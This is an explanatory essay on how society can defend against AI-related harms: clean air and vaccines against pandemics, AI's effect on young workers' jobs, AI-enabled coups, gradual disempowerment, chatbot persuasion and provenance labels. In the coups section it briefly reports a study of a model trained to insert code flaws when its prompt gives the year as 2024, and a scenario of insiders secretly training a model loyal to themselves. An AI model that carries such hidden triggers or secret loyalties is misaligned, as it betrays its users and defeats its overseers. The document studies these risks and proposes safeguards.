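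Cleaner indoor air protects people even if they don't know about an outbreak. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter indoor air, or use ultraviolet light to disable germs. All three work on almost any airborne pathogen. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of infectious material in the air is roughly inversely proportional to the number of clean air changes per hour. If a classroom gets two changes an hour and the school adds filters equivalent to another eight, the concentration falls to a fifth. Under the usual model of airborne infection, a pupil who had a 30% chance of catching the disease during a day in that room would then have about a 7% chance.

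The effect on an epidemic is smaller, because people also infect one another at home and in conversation at close range. If each sick person would normally infect three others, half of them in buildings with improved air, then preventing four-fifths of the infections in those buildings would still leave each sick person infecting 1.8 others on average. The outbreak would grow more slowly but wouldn't stop.

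An air cleaner made by taping a fan to a few furnace filters costs about $100, so a school could equip 40 classrooms for $4,000 within weeks, while proper ventilation work takes years. Newer far-UVC lamps cut airborne bacteria by about 98% in a 2022 test in a room-sized chamber, but researchers are still studying their long-term safety and the ozone they produce. Few trials have been done in real schools and care homes, and their results are mixed. In 2023 the American engineers' society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings, but it is largely voluntary.

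Amodei's doubts about physical protections apply less to air filters than to other measures, because nobody has to organize the rollout of filters that are already running when an outbreak starts.

### Vaccines and treatments

A vaccine must usually match its pathogen, so most of the work starts after someone has identified the pathogen. For COVID-19, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed a vaccine within days of the genome's publication in January 2020. The first volunteer received it in March, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 2, 326 days after the genome came out. The US government alone spent more than $10 billion to speed up the process. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any dose.

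CEPI, an international organization that funds vaccines, wants to have a vaccine ready for first authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days. The plan is to do as much as possible beforehand, with researchers developing trial vaccines for each major family of viruses and companies keeping factories that can switch between products. Even 100 days is a long time, as the following figures show for an outbreak with 100 infections on the first day.

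| Infections double every | Infections after 100 days, if nothing else changes |
|---|---|
| 5 days | About 105 million |
| 10 days | About 102,000 |
| 20 days | 3,200 |

Masks and clean air would therefore strongly affect whether a fast vaccine came in time. Any measure that lengthens the doubling time from five days to ten reduces the toll on day 100 about a thousandfold, though few populations would keep up strict precautions for that long.

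Doctors can also use treatments that don't depend on the pathogen. In June 2020 a British trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that calms the body's overreaction to infection, cut deaths by about a third among COVID-19 patients on ventilators. An effective antiviral pill designed for coronaviruses wasn't available until the end of 2021. Medicines already exist for a few known threats. For example, the United States says it has enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country.

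The US health department weakened one part of the country's preparations for new threats in August 2025, when it began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the fastest type to redesign. Britain is spending more, and has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

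OpenAI gives vetted groups free access to GPT-Rosalind for work on disease monitoring, epidemic modeling, vaccines, drugs and non-drug protections, according to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. CEPI is one of the program's partners, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*. OpenAI's June action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

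AI will help most where thinking is the slow part, which it often isn't in vaccine development. Designing the COVID-19 vaccine took days, while testing and manufacturing it took the rest of the year. AI could still save months by helping researchers rule out candidates that would fail in trials. It might also help find treatments that work against whole families of viruses, and researchers could test those treatments before they are needed.

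### Where attackers and defenders each have the advantage

An infection can spread from one person to the next in days, while a vaccine takes months. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, because the pathogen then copies itself. Hendrycks and his coauthors therefore have good reasons to think biology favors attackers.

Those advantages begin only after an attacker has made something that works. Until then, attackers face more difficulty in biology than in computing. A criminal whose $20 cyberattack fails can try another company the same afternoon. A failed biology experiment can waste weeks of work and materials bought from a supplier who may be watching. The person doing the experiment may be the first to fall ill. Attackers also can't rehearse an epidemic to learn how the pathogen will behave among people.

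Defenders also have protections that an attacker can't easily design around. An airborne virus can change enough to escape a vaccine, but it still has to travel on particles that a good filter will catch. These protections are also useful in ordinary years, since cleaner air in classrooms means less flu. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, calls DNA screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, whether the next pandemic is natural or not.

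How well the obstacles work depends on who the attacker is. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that sets out nine layers of defense. According to the analysis, governments can block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly can't block a state, which has its own laboratories, and must deter it instead. The trial with beginners is therefore most informative about lone attackers, whom DNA screening and model safeguards are best placed to stop.

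Time is short even for that group. In early 2025, about two and a half years before the screening rules take full effect, OpenAI warned that its models were close to helping beginners. Open-weight models have probably passed that level already, though the Cambridge trial suggests it wasn't enough to make beginners dangerous. If the developers are right about their 2026 models, open-weight equivalents could arrive before the rules are fully in force.

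## Damage without an attacker: jobs, concentrated power and public trust

Employers who cause mass unemployment are each doing something legal that makes sense for them, and so is a government that automates its offices or a company that trains a chatbot to be more convincing. Nobody can prevent the resulting harm by blocking one person, the way a company that makes DNA can stop an attack by refusing a suspicious customer.

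Competition can push firms toward a result that none of them wants. Suppose ten firms could each save $1 million by giving their trainees' work to AI. Each firm that did so would later cost the industry $2 million, split evenly among the ten because they all recruit from the same pool of experienced people. A firm that drops its trainees therefore saves $1 million and bears only $200,000 of the loss it causes, for a gain of $800,000. But if all ten do the same, each saves $1 million and loses $2 million, leaving it $1 million worse off.

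Defense has a narrower meaning here than it does against criminals, because there is no intruder to keep out. Society can still limit people's losses, for example through unemployment benefits, and preserve their power to reverse changes that turn out badly, for example through elections.

### Jobs and incomes

By late 2026, AI had not caused widespread unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate fell to 4% in November, its lowest since January 2025, although the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and 178,000 people left the workforce. Employers still had nearly 7.4 million openings, and layoffs in October were the lowest since mid-2024, according to Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026).

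The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task outright rather than to help with it.

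Brynjolfsson and his coauthors don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used one of those surveys and found that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026. Both findings can be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop is missing from a software company's payroll without being unemployed.

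Employers' explanations for job cuts are hard to trust. They blamed AI for about 21,000 (28%) of the 75,321 cuts they announced in November, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026). However, announced cuts for the year were down 41%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, call much of the blame placed on AI "AI washing". In one survey they cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasizing AI because it sounds better than money trouble. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to tick a box on their layoff notices if AI played a part. By late May 2026 one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons to leave a box on a legal form blank, and they have reasons to mention AI to investors, so AI's true share of job cuts probably lies between the New York figure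 and 28%.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the effect on jobs will stay gradual even as AI improves. A software engineer decides what to build, writes the code, checks it and takes responsibility for it, and AI has mainly sped up the writing. In a study of 100,000 developers, AI agents increased the amount of code about eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. The time engineers spend on other tasks explains much of the difference. If an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code and AI makes that instant, she can do at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much work as before. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings around it.

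Narayanan and Kapoor have strong evidence on what has happened so far, but their forecast also depends on people continuing to make the decisions and check the work. They argue that law and custom can keep people in that role, but a firm under pressure from cheaper competitors may decide that an AI check is good enough. Slow change can also add up. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers has been growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for ten years, there would be roughly a quarter fewer such jobs than otherwise, even if there were no mass layoffs.

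People who expect a sudden shock mostly expect it in a recession, when firms short of money have the strongest reason to automate. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will displace about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, over a decade, and warns that a downturn could speed this up (IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026)). American employers displaced 7.4 million workers from 2023 to 2025, or about 2.5 million a year, according to official figures in Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026). Spread evenly over the decade, the forecast losses would add at most 1.5 million a year, an increase of 60%. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs in a two-year recession, annual displacement would be two and a half times its recent level, not counting the jobs that any recession destroys.

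A recession now would leave office workers in a worse position than past recessions did. In Fortune (2025), the economist Murat Tasci noted that knowledge workers hold nearly 45% of jobs, up from 30% in the early 1980s, and warned that they might wait a long time to be rehired. Euronews (2026) describes how the research firm Citrini frightened investors in February 2026 with a scenario in which unemployment passes 10% by 2028. Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* replies that habit and inertia will probably slow automation. Telephone companies, for instance, could have automated their exchanges in the 1920s but kept human operators for decades. The jobs data since 2022 fit that reply better, but they can't rule out a sharp rise in unemployment, because the United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT came out.

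The main existing defense is unemployment insurance, which the United States set up in the 1930s to support people between jobs. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* lists its weaknesses. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Florida pays for only 12. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages. In 2022 the government reported that almost three-quarters of the unemployed people who might have qualified had not applied. Even in the calm job market of November 2026, 28% of unemployed Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, longer than most states pay benefits (ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026)).

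Unemployment insurance is also poorly targeted, because it pays workers who lose a job, while the damage so far has fallen on young people who never got one. Most of them haven't earned enough to qualify. Brookings found reasons to be skeptical of retraining as an alternative, based on evidence from existing programs.

### Rulers who need fewer people

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 against it about two and a half hours later, and he lifted it before morning. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it partly credited soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders halfheartedly. Drones and AI systems that simply obeyed the president would have carried out the same orders without hesitation.

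*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes three ways that AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. People inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the army might then buy it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone who tried to stop them.

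No one had carried out such a coup by late 2026, so the argument is mostly extrapolation, but some of the capabilities involved already exist. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Bales notes that facial recognition makes video surveillance useful on a previously impossible scale, and that states can use such tools to identify protesters. These examples show that hidden behavior and large-scale surveillance are possible, but they fall far short of showing that anyone could use them to take over a country.

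Davidson and his coauthors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and governments to forbid military AI that one person controls. They also want outside auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems so that no single office has a monopoly. Governments could adopt such rules more easily now, while their armies still consist mostly of people, because a president who already commanded loyal machines would have little reason to give up control of them.

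The best reply to all this is that armies will adopt AI slowly. They buy new equipment slowly, and an AI system that fails in battle gets people killed, so generals have reasons to keep soldiers in charge. But armies also compete with one another, and a general who fears that a rival's machines will react faster has a reason to hurry. A coup plotter also wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because enough machines to hold a parliament building for a night might be enough.

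People could also lose power gradually, without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that firms and governments serve people's interests partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles one at a time, each step could be an improvement and still leave ordinary people with a little less influence. The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation could use the money to influence politicians, who would then pass laws that favored more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in existential catastrophe even without a hostile AI system or any single great advance. A milder version, in which most people could still vote but the government had little need to listen to them, would still be a large-scale harm.

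Oil offers a partial test, because a government funded by oil depends less on its people's work. In the US, by contrast, more than 80% of federal revenue comes from personal income taxes and payroll taxes, most of which people pay out of their wages. Several oil-rich monarchies tax their citizens little and give them little say in government. Norway found oil in 1969 and has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. It already had strong courts, parties and unions when the money arrived, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its people's work. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to teach, police and defend the country, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with advanced AI might not need its people for such work.

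*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because building better AI takes chip factories, power stations and investors who trust the courts, and a country whose institutions were failing might not be able to maintain all of these. People could also use AI themselves to notice what was happening and organize against it. These are good reasons to doubt that the process would run to its end, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could begin, and a country could suffer a great deal of damage before it stopped.

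### Persuasion, fakes and labels

Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI has not yet manipulated elections in the way many people predicted. But experiments published in 2025 show that a conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions more than an advertisement does.

In one of the largest studies of AI persuasion, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to each person made the models only slightly more persuasive. Training a model to persuade or telling it to pack its answers with facts had a much larger effect. The most persuasive models also tended to make more false statements. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election. It moved likely Trump voters toward her by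 about four points on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that researchers had measured for advertisements in earlier elections.

A campaign would still have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and the people in these experiments were paid to. If one voter in fifty had such a conversation and moved four points, the average would move by less than a tenth of a point. People already talk to chatbots about the news by choice, so a more worrying possibility is that a popular chatbot leans slightly to one side, by accident or because its owner wants it to. It could reach more people than any campaign. Chatbots' ability to persuade can also do good. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

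People and software have both been poor at detecting fakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies of how well people recognize AI-made images, voices, video and text, and found that people were right about 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. OpenAI released a detection tool in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a teacher had used it to check 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, it would have caught 26 of those and wrongly flagged 81 that students wrote themselves. OpenAI withdrew the tool within six months. Later tools have done better in tests, but they tend to do much worse on fakes from the internet than on the examples their makers trained them on.

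A provenance label is a signed record of where a file came from. A camera or an AI tool attaches the record, and a website can show it to viewers. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labeled AI-generated video to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to click on the description to see the notice. Labels also may not achieve much when people do see them. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans messages about public policy. Most people told that AI had written a message believed the label, but the message changed their opinions just as much as it did without the label.

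Labels are more promising for proving that something is real than for exposing fakes. A forger can strip the label from a fake or use a tool that never adds one, so viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing label. But a news photographer who wants to be believed has good reason to keep the label attached. Labels would help most against politicians who dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated, provided platforms stop deleting the labels.

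### Late warnings and officials who benefit

Unlike a ransomware attack on a hospital, the decline in young people's job prospects has no date on which it clearly became an emergency. The employment gap that Brynjolfsson and his coauthors measured widened steadily, but never enough in a single month to make anyone act. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, warns that AI could be causing pockets of disruption that national figures don't easily reveal. Unemployment among new graduates had reached 5.6% by early 2026, when the national rate gave little cause for alarm.

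The people with the authority to prevent these harms may also benefit from them. Governments generally want to stop ransomware, but one that uses AI to watch its critics has little reason to limit surveillance, and a party whose chatbot wins votes is unlikely to ban political chatbots. Many voters own shares, usually through a pension fund, in the companies that are automating other people's jobs.

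Recovery can also be harder than after a cyberattack, because people who have gained power from AI can use it to resist reform, whereas criminals have no say in how a hospital rebuilds its network. They can fund candidates, influence the choice of judges and buy newspapers. Governments are also slow to give up powers they acquired in an emergency. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that terrorism with dynamite helped bring about expanded FBI surveillance. Voters might be unable to reverse a concentration of power by its twentieth year, even if they could have done so in its second.

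### How fast existing institutions have adapted

One objection is that the defenses already exist. Voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it, competition law can break up a monopoly, and social insurance can support people who lose their jobs. These institutions don't depend on anyone predicting what AI will do, though they have adapted at very different speeds.

| Problem | What institutions did | How long it took |
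|---|---|---|
| Martial law in South Korea, 2024 | Parliament voted it down, and the Constitutional Court later removed the president | About two and a half hours, then four months |
| Job losses from COVID-19 | Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits | Two weeks from the declaration of a national emergency |
| Google's monopoly in online search | A federal judge ordered Google to change how it does business | Nearly five years from the government's lawsuit |
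| The Great Depression | Congress created unemployment insurance | Nearly six years from the stock market crash |
| Job losses from foreign trade | The first workers qualified for a program that Congress created in 1962 | Seven years from the law |

The fast responses were to emergencies that everyone could see. Congress has temporarily expanded unemployment insurance nine times, according to Equitable Growth, so it would probably do so again if AI put millions of people out of work in a few months. Some of the money might be wasted. Government auditors estimated that fraudsters took at least $100 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, partly because states were rushing to pay claims through old computer systems.

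The Google case shows how much a market can change during a slow legal response. The government sued in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed. By the time the judge ruled on remedies in September 2025, chatbots had become serious competitors to search engines, and he cited them as a reason for restraint. New technology had brought some of the competition the lawsuit sought, but it could equally have strengthened the monopoly during those five years.

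Trade is the most discouraging precedent because officials foresaw the harm. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance because it expected some people to lose their jobs to imports, but the program failed to reach many of them, as Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recounts. Workers had to show that trade had caused their layoff, and for the first seven years nobody succeeded. Congress let the program stop accepting new applicants in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. A program for people who lose their jobs to AI would also have trouble establishing the cause of a layoff, since even economists with millions of payroll records can't say which jobs AI has taken. It would be simpler to help anyone who is out of work for a long time, whatever the reason.

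Voters respond to economic pain without anyone having to prove its cause. In November 2026 American voters gave Democrats control of Congress, partly because they were angry about the cost of living. But a new majority still has to agree on a law, and the president can veto it. Legislators can avoid some of that delay by writing the response in advance. For example, unemployment benefits could automatically last longer once long-term unemployment passed a set level. The United States already has such a program, Extended Benefits, but its triggers are so badly designed that it has done little in most recessions. Congress could fix them now, before it knows whether the next recession will involve AI.
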